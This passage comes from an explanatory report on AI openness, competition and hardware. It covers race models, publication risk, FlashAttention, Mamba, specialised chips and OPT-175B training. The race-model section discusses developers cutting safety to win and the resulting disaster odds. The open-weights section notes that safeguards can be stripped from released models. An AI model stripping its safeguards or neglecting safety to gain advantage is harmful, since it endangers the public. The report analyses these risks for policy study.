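The innovator gains from having a rival only under two conditions. First, the rival's approach has to be different enough. Bessen and Maskin require *p*₂ to exceed 2*p*₁ ÷ (1 + *p*₁), which is about 67% in the example. If the rival raised the chance of success only from 50% to 60%, the chain would average one and a half inventions, and half of that is less than the innovator would get alone. Second, competition must leave enough profit. With the numbers in the table, each firm has to keep at least 40% of an invention's value, so a price war that left each with 30% would make the innovator worse off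 than if it had no rival.

AI developers that all train similar models on similar data may fail the first condition. They are more likely to meet it if, for example, one tries text diffusion and another tries a new kind of reasoning. Some cost or delay must also keep imitators from all entering at once and driving profit to zero. In AI, imitators face the cost of a large training run, though distillation reduces it.

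When each invention builds on the last, patents do worse than they do for a single invention because the holder can block the next step. The holder could in principle sell a rival a licence, but it doesn't know how much the rival's research will cost. It may set a fee that only a low-cost rival can pay, so a high-cost rival never makes the inventions it would have made. Bessen and Maskin find that, when inventions build on each other, society is better off without patents on average, provided that very valuable inventions are not too rare and high research costs are uncommon.

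They don't analyse trade secrets, because they consider only inventions that firms would otherwise patent. They accept in passing that if the first inventor could keep all the technical information secret, others would find improvements very hard to make and the inventor would probably continue alone, as in the top row of the table. A secret is also harder to license than a patent, because a buyer can't judge its value without learning it. So their argument for imitation probably applies to secrecy too, but they didn't prove it.

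### Bostrom on openness in the short and long run

Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if developers open up what they already have, more people can use it in the short term at almost no extra cost. He thought this benefit would be small in 2017, because so much was already public.

For periods long enough to include new research, Bostrom distinguishes a rule that makes all developers more open from one developer's choice to be more open. The rule reduces duplicated work but also reduces the profit from research, so he can't say whether it speeds up progress. When one developer chooses to be more open, its rivals gain its results and keep their reasons to invest. His best guess is that this speeds up progress, especially in theory and in better ways of doing things. He mentions a counterexample by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, in which free inventions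 crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

He thinks that in the long run the effect on speed matters less than the effect on competition. He considers two problems: how to make extremely capable AI do what its designers intend, and how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

Openness makes it harder to ensure that AI behaves as intended when developers are close together in the race. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test safety measures after the rest of the system is finished. It can take that time if it has a year's lead, but with only a month's lead it would have to let somebody else go first. Similarly, if safe AI is slower, a developer far ahead could accept a system that runs at a hundredth of the speed, at least for a while, but one in a close race would lose if it did so.

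Openness also makes it less likely that one small group takes all the benefits. Bostrom sees the appeal of this, but worries that many independent developers may be unable to agree on limits. If a technology makes attack much easier than defence, each additional owner raises the chance that somebody uses it.

He also argues that secrecy favours large organisations. If each group has to make every discovery itself, small groups are at a great disadvantage, because the chance of winning rises more than proportionally with size. If all groups share ideas and the winner adds one last insight, the chance rises only roughly in proportion to size. Byrnes's small group with a brain-like method would therefore do best in a field where ideas are shared.

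His conclusions differ by what developers share:

| What developers share | Main benefit | Main risk | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Wider use, less duplicated work | A closer race when advanced AI is near | Better early than late |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can check and improve them | May reveal other secrets | Clearly good |
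| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust each other | Few | Generally good |

Bostrom points out a drawback of the advice to share science early and stop sharing later. People often favour openness because it commits developers to sharing the benefits of AI, and a developer that can stop sharing its science whenever it likes has made no such commitment.

His main worry also depends on how much shared methods narrow the gap between developers. He expected developers with equal access to algorithms to differ mainly in compute and data. If compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues estimated, publishing methods would remove only a small part of a well-funded leader's advantage. Openness would then be less dangerous than he feared among developers with very different budgets, and more relevant among those with similar budgets.

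### A race in which knowledge can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of developers who can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

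A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Differences in capability usually decide the race when *μ* is large, so cutting safety gains little, but when *μ* is small, cutting safety can easily turn a losing team into a winner.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster with two teams:

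| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk falls when enmity falls or capability matters more, and it usually rises with the number of teams. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is 60% if the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and about 67% in each of the other cases.

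Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can raise the risk. With *e* = 1, suppose the leader's capability is 1.6 and the other team's is 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of half its capability, or 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the follower drops all precautions to try to win and scores 1.5. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

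Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when the gap is large. If the follower's capability were 0.6, the leader could choose complete safety and still win, but it wouldn't know this if capabilities were private. Across all possible gaps, public knowledge is less safe than private when enmity is high and *μ* is above 1, because the danger it adds in close races exceeds the safety it adds in the others. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, public knowledge is safer.

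"Information" here means knowledge of how capable the teams are. A developer that publishes test scores but no methods changes only what its rivals know. Sharing methods is different because it changes the capabilities themselves. If two teams with public capabilities shared enough to halve the range of their differences from 4 to 2, the risk at *e* = 1 would rise from 23% to 42%, which illustrates Bostrom's worry about close competition.

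The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, although in practice some safety work also makes a product better. In the model, teams choose once and never learn during the race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Teams judge the risk correctly, whereas a real developer may wrongly think it is safe. Governments and customers cannot use public information to demand more caution.

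The assumption that the highest score always wins turns out to matter a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability that depends on the size of the lead:

chance that team 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0, luck alone determines the winner, and as *m* becomes very large, the leading team always wins, as in the 2013 model. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity and *μ* = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. In less decisive races, neglecting safety improves a team's chance of winning by less, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

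They expect a race to be decisive when the technology improves on an existing one, and less so when researchers have to search widely for something that works. By that reasoning, a race to build bigger language models is fairly decisive, and a search for Byrnes's unknown method is not. The case for secrecy about capabilities would then be stronger in the race to build bigger models.

The historical examples given by Emery-Xu and colleagues include one in which ignorance was harmful. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By the time Americans learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In another example, the Americans learned from the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 that a close rival was slightly ahead, and they sped up their own programme, as the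 2013 model predicts. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

Sharing can also be part of a bargain, although all of these versions treat it as outside the teams' control. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because both sides prefer it to a race. Sharing discoveries that helped with the forbidden technology would defeat the pact's purpose.

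### Who gains more from publication, attackers or defenders

Withholding can also be a way to keep AI from people who would misuse it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. They left aside the general benefits of open science, and their main analysis covered deliberate misuse rather than accidents.

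To judge how much publication helps an attacker, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the attacker would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. A government with excellent researchers may discover a method on its own. A person with no technical skill may be unable to do anything with a paper. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, who can apply the idea but couldn't have discovered it.

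Who benefits most from a release depends on what it contains. A paper with a new insight helps skilled groups most, while code helps people who couldn't write it from the description. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Among commercial rivals, withholding a paper probably slows mid-sized developers the most, because a leading company may be only a few months from finding the method on its own, and a small group may lack the compute to use it.

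For defenders, it also matters whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to millions of computers. Attackers can often find such flaws themselves, so keeping quiet about them offers limited protection. A weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003 was harder to fix. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the key that opened every door, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, lock by lock.

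Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI misuse resembles the lock example, because the weakness it exploits is hard to fix. For example, criminals have used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Software that detects machine-made speech or text may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening every telephone call would be expensive and intrusive.

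The defenders are often large technology companies, which gain less from publication because they are the most likely to find an insight on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. By their criteria, AI that finds software flaws might be an exception, because defenders can fix those flaws if they find them before attackers do.

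Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should ignore the usual argument that somebody else will publish the result anyway, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice for setting a publication norm, because otherwise everyone could use that argument to justify publishing. It is less helpful to one developer whose competitors have already decided to publish, since withholding the result would protect hardly anyone.

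*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument to the weights of very capable general-purpose models. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards or train it further for a harmful purpose. Fixing a flaw takes a lot of research, and the developer can't recall the old version or make users adopt the corrected one. Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had done more good than harm until then, but expected the risks to outweigh the benefits for some future models. They suggested releasing models in stages, or giving researchers and auditors controlled access without handing over the weights.

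Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, similarly describe the choice as one about what to release, when, and to whom. They trace much of the disagreement to different beliefs about how likely misuse is, whether delay would prevent it, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. They also want established institutions to oversee these decisions, so that a company can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep profitable research to itself. Seven years later, *Beyond the Binary* still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

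## Benchmarks and chip designs: what hardware fit is worth in practice

The simplest way to measure hardware fit is to run two methods on the same chip and time them. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text. Researchers already favoured attention over other methods, yet until 2022 the usual programs for it ran several times slower than the chips allowed.

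### FlashAttention: more operations in less time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, attention uses three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get scores. An operation named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per token, then

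output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ) × *V*

A text of *N* tokens has *N*² attention scores, so doubling its length quadruples the work of computing them. By 2022 researchers had invented many approximate methods that skip or merge some of the scores. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that many of these methods used fewer operations but ran no faster, and that few developers had adopted them. The researchers who invented them had counted arithmetic operations and mostly ignored the time a chip spends moving data.

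The A100, the Nvidia data-centre chip in the experiments, has 40–80 gigabytes of main memory, which delivers 1.5–2 terabytes a second. It also has a small, fast memory next to each of its 108 processors. These hold only 192 kilobytes each but together deliver about 19 terabytes a second. A standard attention program makes little use of the fast memory:

1. It multiplies queries by keys and writes all *N*² scores to main memory.
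2. It reads the scores back, turns them into weights, and writes *N*² weights to main memory.
3. It reads the weights back and multiplies them by the values.

GPT-2, an early language model, has 64 numbers in each query and handles 1,024 tokens at a time. A table of queries therefore holds about 65,000 numbers, while the table of scores holds about a million. Most of the memory traffic comes from the table of scores, which isn't needed after the calculation.

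FlashAttention never writes that table to main memory. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in fast memory, then loads one block of keys and values at a time and runs each block of queries against it. It computes the scores, weights and partial output in fast memory, and writes only the partial output and two extra numbers per row to main memory.

Those two numbers solve a problem with softmax, which needs the total of a whole row before it can produce any weight. Suppose a row has scores 1 and 3 in one block, and 2 and 5 in the next. After the first block, the program stores the highest score so far, 3, and the total e^(1−3) + e^(3−3) ≈ 1.135. The second block has a higher score, 5, so the program multiplies the old total by e^(3−5) and adds the new terms. This gives about 1.203, the same total it would get from all four scores at once. The program rescales the partial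 output in the same way, so the final result is exact.

Training also requires a backward pass (backpropagation), which needs the scores again. FlashAttention recalculates them from the blocks, because that is faster than fetching them from main memory. Dao and colleagues measured both passes on a medium-sized GPT-2:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
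| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard program in less than a fifth of the time. Moving the standard program's 40.3 gigabytes at the A100's memory speed takes 20–27 milliseconds, roughly half to two-thirds of that program's running time. An estimate of algorithmic progress that counts only operations would show FlashAttention as slightly worse, because its whole gain comes from better utilisation of the hardware.

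How much time FlashAttention saves over a complete training run depends heavily on the program it replaces. Training the medium GPT-2 on eight A100s took 21 days with a popular library from the company Hugging Face, 11.5 days with Nvidia's better-tuned Megatron, and 6.9 days with FlashAttention. For BERT, an older language model, Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with the code Nvidia had used to set a speed record, and the time fell only from 20 minutes to 17.4. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, puts the usual gain over standard code at 2–3×.

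Approximate methods were not useless. On a set of tasks with 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, all six that Dao and colleagues tested ran faster than standard attention:

| Method | Speed relative to standard attention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 1.0× | 59.3% |
| FlashAttention | 2.4× | 59.8% |
| Linformer | 2.5× | 54.9% |
| Linear attention | 2.3× | 59.6% |
| Performer | 1.8× | 58.9% |
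| Local attention | 1.7× | 56.0% |
| Smyrf | 1.7× | 57.9% |
| Reformer | 1.3× | 57.6% |
| FlashAttention with skipped blocks | 2.8× | 59.6% |

Only Linformer was faster than the exact method, and it lost about five points of accuracy. Approximation worked best when it suited the chip. The version in the last row skips whole blocks of scores, so the remaining work stays regular. FlashAttention still does work that grows with *N*², and in a test of the attention step alone, some approximate methods began to run faster than it between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

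All this made it harder for alternatives to compete with attention. An alternative that would have been twice as fast as attention in 2021 might have been slower a year later, even though it hadn't changed.

### Mamba and the cost of leaving attention behind

State-space models are one of the main rival families. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. A state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary, the state, and updates it with each token. In simplified form,

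*h*(*t*) = *a* × *h*(*t* − 1) + *b* × *x*(*t*)

where *h* is the state, *x* is the new input, *a* sets how much of the old state survives, and *b* sets how much of the input enters.

Until 2023, the leading versions used the same settings *a* and *b* for every token, so researchers could rewrite the whole calculation as a convolution, which GPUs do quickly. But a model with fixed settings can't ignore filler or hold on to an important word. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the settings depend on the input. On a test that requires copying certain tokens and ignoring others, this change alone raised one simple model's accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%.

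Gu and Dao explain that earlier researchers saw the appeal of input-dependent settings but kept to fixed ones because the alternative was too slow. This is unusually direct evidence that hardware fit can steer research. The convolution doesn't work with variable settings, so the program has to update the state one token at a time, and the states for all the tokens together take up many times more memory than the input (16 times in Gu and Dao's speed tests).

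They had to write a special GPU program to get round both problems. It loads the settings into fast memory, updates the state there, and writes only the output to main memory. As in FlashAttention, it recalculates intermediate results during the backward pass. To avoid going token by token, it uses the fact that two updates in a row have the same form as one:

*h*(2) = *a*₂*a*₁ × *h*(0) + (*a*₂*b*₁*x*(1) + *b*₂*x*(2))

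Different parts of the chip can therefore combine neighbouring pairs of updates at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 tokens, this takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 consecutive steps, plus a similar number of rounds to fill in the states in between.

The finished program ran 20–40 times faster than a standard version of the same calculation. On sequences longer than about 2,000 tokens, it was also faster than FlashAttention-2, an improved version of FlashAttention. When generating text, Mamba produced 4–5 times as many tokens a second as a transformer of similar size, because it had no growing store of keys and values and could serve more requests at once.

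### Rebuilding Mamba around matrix multiplication

Mamba still couldn't use the matrix units that give an AI chip most of its speed, because its updates are not matrix multiplications. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) redesigned it as Mamba-2, whose updates mostly are matrix multiplications. Mamba-2 is somewhat less flexible, because large groups of numbers in its state fade at the same rate, whereas each number in Mamba's state fades at its own rate.

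With a shared rate, the effect of an earlier token on a later one is a product of two vectors, multiplied by a single number for the fading between them. A GPU can calculate these products for a whole stretch of text as one matrix multiplication, much as it does for attention. Mamba-2 therefore cuts the text into chunks, uses matrix multiplication within each chunk, and passes the state from one chunk to the next.

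By Dao and Gu's count, the new algorithm needs about as many operations as the older kind for a state of the same size, but it runs 2–8 times faster. The speedup therefore comes almost entirely from better hardware fit. The new algorithm can also use a state eight times as large with little slowdown.

Mamba-2 can also be compared with attention. If *T* is the number of tokens and *N* is now the size of the state, attention takes about *T*²*N* operations and Mamba-2 about *TN*². With a typical state size of 128, Mamba-2 needs a sixteenth of the operations at 2,048 tokens but is only as fast as FlashAttention-2. At 16,000 tokens it needs less than a hundredth of the operations and is six times faster. The comparison is rough because these counts leave out constant factors, but most of the theoretical saving clearly doesn't become a gain in speed, even though Mamba-2 was redesigned for the chip.

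Mamba also had a disadvantage in large training runs. Developers split each layer of a big model across several GPUs, which then have to exchange partial results, and Mamba needed twice as many exchanges as a transformer. These exchanges may already take 10–20% of the time in large transformer runs, so doubling them would have added the same amount again. Dao and Gu rearranged the layer to remove the extra exchange. They named the software and techniques built up around transformers as a major obstacle to adopting any new design.

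Mamba-2 shows that adapting a model to hardware can make it less capable. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Gu and Dao, write that Mamba-2 sacrificed some expressive power for training speed and simplicity, and that it performs worse than the original Mamba when running each takes the same resources. Mamba-2 can't reliably tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

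Mamba-3 restores some of that power by using arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while a state-space model generates text, because the chip spends most of that time fetching the state. Lahoti and colleagues built a version that does up to four times as much arithmetic on each state fetched but takes about as long to generate text. With 1.5 billion parameters, that version scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer and 1.9 points higher than Mamba-2 on a set of language tests.

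That is a good result for a design without any attention, but the test was run at a scale far below the frontier. In another small-scale test, which was less favourable, *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) swapped only the attention step and found that Mamba-2 came much closer to ordinary attention than older linear attention did, but did not quite match it.

### Hybrids in 2025 and 2026

A fixed-size state can't hold everything, so pure state-space models struggle to look up or copy exact details from a long text. Most large models with state-space layers therefore keep some attention. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia described hybrids in which only about 8% of the layers are attention layers. With inputs of about 65,000 tokens, they generated text up to three times as fast as similar-sized transformers on Nvidia's H100. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports 3.3 times the throughput of a similar-sized Qwen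 transformer with 8,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens. Both figures come from Nvidia, which makes the chips, and most of the rival models were trained on different data, so these comparisons are better evidence about speed than about quality.

The cleanest large comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models and their training details. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the institute's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 transformer with Gated DeltaNet, a relative of Mamba-2. They adjusted the sizes so both models had about the same number of parameters and trained at about the same speed.

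The hybrid reached the same error on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer. The two ran equally fast, so the hybrid saved time as well as operations. Its efficiency gain was about 1.5× on web text and 2× on MMLU. If the field's methods become 3× more efficient each year, that equals five to seven months of progress.

Scores on particular subjects were more mixed:

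| Test scores | Olmo 3 after pretraining | Hybrid after pretraining | Olmo 3 after further training | Hybrid after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

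The hybrid started out worse at code and general questions but later caught up. But Merrill and colleagues changed the batch size and some of the data for the later stage, so the right-hand columns show the effect of the design less clearly. The hybrid's biggest advantage was on long texts. On a test with 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9, while the hybrid scored 76.9 with the same method of extending the text length and 85.0 with a newer method.

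Merrill and colleagues saw no consensus yet on whether hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching, although several Chinese developers had already trained large ones. Still, state-space layers went from a research curiosity to products in about two years, much faster than the thirty-year delay Hooker describes for neural networks. This happened because researchers kept reshaping the method until it suited GPUs. The version that reached the market was a compromise made to fit the hardware, and it still contains attention.

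### Designing for the chip from the start

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, treats the chip as a constraint from the outset. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a model whose main design choices each answer a hardware limit:

- DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network, to reduce the arithmetic per token.
- Its version of attention stores keys and values in compressed form, which saves memory.
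- Much of the training used 8-bit numbers, which are cheaper to move and multiply than 16-bit ones.
- The model drafts several tokens ahead, which speeds up generation.
- DeepSeek connected its GPUs through a network with only two layers of switches, to keep costs down.

In *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), DeepSeek applied the same approach to skipping attention scores. The method combines a coarse summary of the whole text with a detailed look at selected parts, and balances arithmetic against memory traffic for modern chips. The paper reports substantial speed-ups over full attention at 64,000 tokens, in both training and generation, with results at least as good on general tests. Older sparse methods often reduced the number of operations without saving time, so DeepSeek chose which scores to skip partly according to what the chip could skip efficiently.

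### Where the chips' own gains came from

Chips have changed to suit the methods too. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a breakdown in a 2023 talk at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. He estimated that the peak speed of a single Nvidia GPU at running AI models had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale | Which methods benefit |
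|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 40% | Those that tolerate rounding |
| Specialised instructions, mainly for matrix multiplication | 12.5× | 37% | Those built on matrix multiplication |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5× | 13% | All |
| Skipping zeros in a fixed pattern | 2× | 10% | Those that can put their zeros in that pattern |

This accounting comes from one company and covers peak speed, which programs rarely reach. But if it is even roughly right, only a small part of the gain was available to every method. By the break-even condition, a method that couldn't use the specialised instructions needed about 12.5 times as large a saving in operations in 2022 as in 2012 to be as competitive.

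Smaller number formats save circuit space as well as memory traffic, but training with them takes care. Nvidia trained its largest Nemotron-H model with 8-bit numbers. It rescaled each table of numbers so that the largest entry fitted the format, and rounded entries that were too small to zero. It also kept the first and last four matrix multiplications in 16-bit. In trials on models with 8 billion parameters, 8-bit training matched or beat 16-bit training on later tests.

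The gains from smaller number formats can't continue for long, because going from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4 leaves very few bits to remove. If manufacturing also improves slowly, chip designers will have to find most of their future gains in specialisation.

### Frozen v2 and Taalas

Google may take specialisation much further. In July 2026, The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* described a server chip with part of the design of Gemini, Google's main AI model, built into the circuits. The article relies on two people with direct knowledge of the project, which is informally named Frozen v2. Employees working on the chip have projected that it could serve 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs, Google's existing AI chips. Google hopes to deploy the new chip as early as 2028.

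The original Frozen design, a proposal led by Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, would also have built Gemini's weights into the chip. Google dropped it because each chip would have worked with only one version of Gemini and would have gone out of date too quickly, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*. Frozen v2 fixes parts of the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and calculations, but lets Google load new weights, so it would remain useful for as long as new versions of Gemini kept the same architecture.

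A TPU can run many different models, so many details of each calculation have to be settled while it runs. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* explains that a fixed design settles some of them in advance, so the chip takes fewer steps and moves less data. The chip should also respond faster. Google's motive is partly a shortage of computing capacity so severe that Google Cloud has turned away customers.

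No outsider can check the projection, because the chip doesn't exist yet. Google has not confirmed the project, and a spokesperson told The Information that not every project goes into production. Google reportedly hasn't decided how much of the architecture to fix, and the gain presumably depends on that. If the projection compares a 2028 chip with a 2026 TPU, part of the advantage will be gone by 2028 because ordinary TPUs will have improved too.

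The projection, even if right, applies only to serving a finished model. Cheaper serving would free other chips for research and training, but it wouldn't make a training run 6 to 10 times cheaper.

Frozen v2 would also make it harder for new architectures to replace old ones. Suppose Google found a design that served three times as many tokens per unit of power on ordinary TPUs, which is roughly the speed advantage Nvidia reports for its hybrids. The old design on a frozen chip would still be at least twice as efficient as the new design on ordinary TPUs. Google would have a good reason to keep the old design until it could build a new chip, even though the new design was better on equal hardware.

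Google seems to have allowed for this risk. It intends to make fewer Frozen chips than TPUs, use them alongside TPUs, and treat this generation partly as a trial, so its researchers could still develop other architectures on general hardware. The choice of what to fix in hardware matters more. Matrix multiplication has been a safe choice for over a decade, while developers have revised attention repeatedly since 2022.

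Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has already built a chip of the kind Google rejected. Its HC1, launched in February 2026, has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, permanently wired into it. Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user and needs none of the expensive separate memory that most AI chips use. The Next Web's *Google is building a chip with Gemini baked into the silicon* compares this with roughly 150 tokens a second per user on a leading Nvidia GPU. The comparison favours Taalas because a GPU normally serves many users at once.

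Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*, an analyst firm's commentary, notes that the figures for speed and power (about 200 watts) come from the company and have not yet been independently checked. HotHardware's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* describes a demonstration at over 16,000 tokens a second, which supports the speed claim but not the power claim.

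| Design | What the chip fixes | What can change | Claimed performance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Frozen | Gemini's weights and architecture | Nothing in the model | None reported | Dropped |
| Frozen v2 | Parts of Gemini's architecture | Weights | 6–10× as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs (employees' projection) | Unconfirmed; 2028 target |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B, including weights | Not the model | About 17,000 tokens a second per user (company claim) | Launched February 2026 |

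The HC1 also illustrates why Google changed its mind. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was about 19 months old when the chip came out. The HC1 also needs a large piece of silicon, with 53 billion transistors, for only 8 billion parameters. At the same density, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 84 such chips.

Taalas may have an answer to the first problem. Futurum points to its two-month manufacturing process, compared with the two to three years that Hooker gave for developing a new chip. If Taalas can turn a new set of weights into silicon that quickly, fixed weights would suit a company that keeps a model in service for a year or more, but still not researchers, who change their models all the time. In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and to combine its technology with AMD's GPUs.

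### Methods that nobody tuned

Every benchmark of this kind compares the programs that implement two methods as well as the methods themselves. Even without FlashAttention, GPT-2 trained twice as fast with Megatron as with the Hugging Face library. Mamba's central step runs 20–40 times slower in a standard program than in Gu and Dao's, so anyone who had tested Mamba with the standard program would probably have given up on it.

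So the methods with good measurements are mostly those whose inventors could also write fast GPU programs. Tri Dao, for example, is an author of FlashAttention and of all three versions of Mamba. Another inventor with an equally good idea might not have had a colleague with that skill. Dao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that each new kind of attention needed its own low-level program, which took considerable effort to write and might not work on other types of GPU. AI systems that write these programs may reduce that effort.

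Researchers can partly correct for poor tuning by calculating a lower limit on a method's running time. Dividing its operations by the chip's peak speed gives one minimum time, and dividing its memory traffic by the memory's speed gives another. The larger of the two is the limit. If it is longer than a rival's measured time, tuning can't make the method faster than the rival on that chip. If it is shorter, the method deserves more work, though nobody knows in advance how close a real program will get to the limit.

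Researchers can't calculate on paper how well a method learns. They have to train models to find out, and slow programs can make that training impractical. Gu and Dao compared how accurately Mamba and rival designs predicted text as the models grew, using passages of 8,000 tokens. They left out some of the results for two rivals, RWKV and RetNet, because the available programs ran out of memory or needed an unrealistic amount of computation. The missing results would have measured quality rather than speed, but getting them still required an efficient program.

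## Engineers' records and staff moves: how much depends on know-how

Besides efficient programs, training a large model takes people who can keep the run going for weeks, notice when it goes wrong, and decide what to try next. Papers usually give the final settings and test scores but leave out most of this work. In Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, engineers who helped build an open model in 2022 complained that this "hidden knowledge" rarely gets attention. Complete logbooks are rare too, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

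The most detailed public record is Meta's 114-page logbook, written by the engineers who trained OPT-175B, a model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explains that the logbook was partly meant to show the "human overhead" required when training at this scale becomes unstable.

### Two months with OPT-175B

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a run on 992 A100 GPUs. It required about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, which would take 34 days at the highest speed the paper reports. The run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Some of the extra 29 days may have been lost to slow running rather than stoppages. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes, quotes a logbook entry that puts the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour. At that rate, the extra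 29 days cost about $1.7 million, whatever the cause.

Broken hardware caused much of the trouble. All the GPUs have to finish a step before any of them can start the next, so one faulty machine stops the rest. Over the two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. From the difference between those numbers, Zhang and colleagues estimate more than 70 automatic restarts as well. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the bad ones, and continued from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

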